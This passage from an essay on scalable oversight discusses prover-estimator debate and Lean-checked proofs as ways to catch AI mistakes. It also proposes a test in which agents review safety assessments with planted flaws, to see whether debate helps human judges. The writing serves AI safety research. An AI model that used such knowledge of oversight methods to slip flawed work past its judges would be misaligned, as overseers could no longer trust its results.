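Resolution hopes to limit undetected mistakes by giving AI more of the work that is easy to check. A computer can verify a proof, so Irving wants people to choose the definitions while AI systems suggest conjectures and prove or refute them. If the proof in the first version of prover-estimator debate had been written in Lean, the computer would have rejected the faulty step. But the computer could not have decided whether the definition of a sturdy argument should allow for an estimator that expects many studies to fail together. A person or an AI has to make that judgment by thinking about how real debaters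 might behave, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about judgments of this kind.

To measure the danger, researchers could write a set of safety assessments, plant serious flaws in half of them, and ask AI agents to review them all. Some human judges would read only the agents' reports, and others would also see a debate between agents. If the debates helped judges find the flaws, researchers would have a reason to trust debate with real research. The flaws would have to be new, since agents may have read about old ones. The test could cover only mistakes that the people who planted them understood.

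Christiano's hope faces the same difficulty. If AI systems do discover how to control superintelligence, people will need a way to tell the real solution from a convincing wrong one before relying on it. Debate is a natural candidate, but the argument for a new alignment method could easily be long, depend partly on judgment, and contain an error that neither debater can find.
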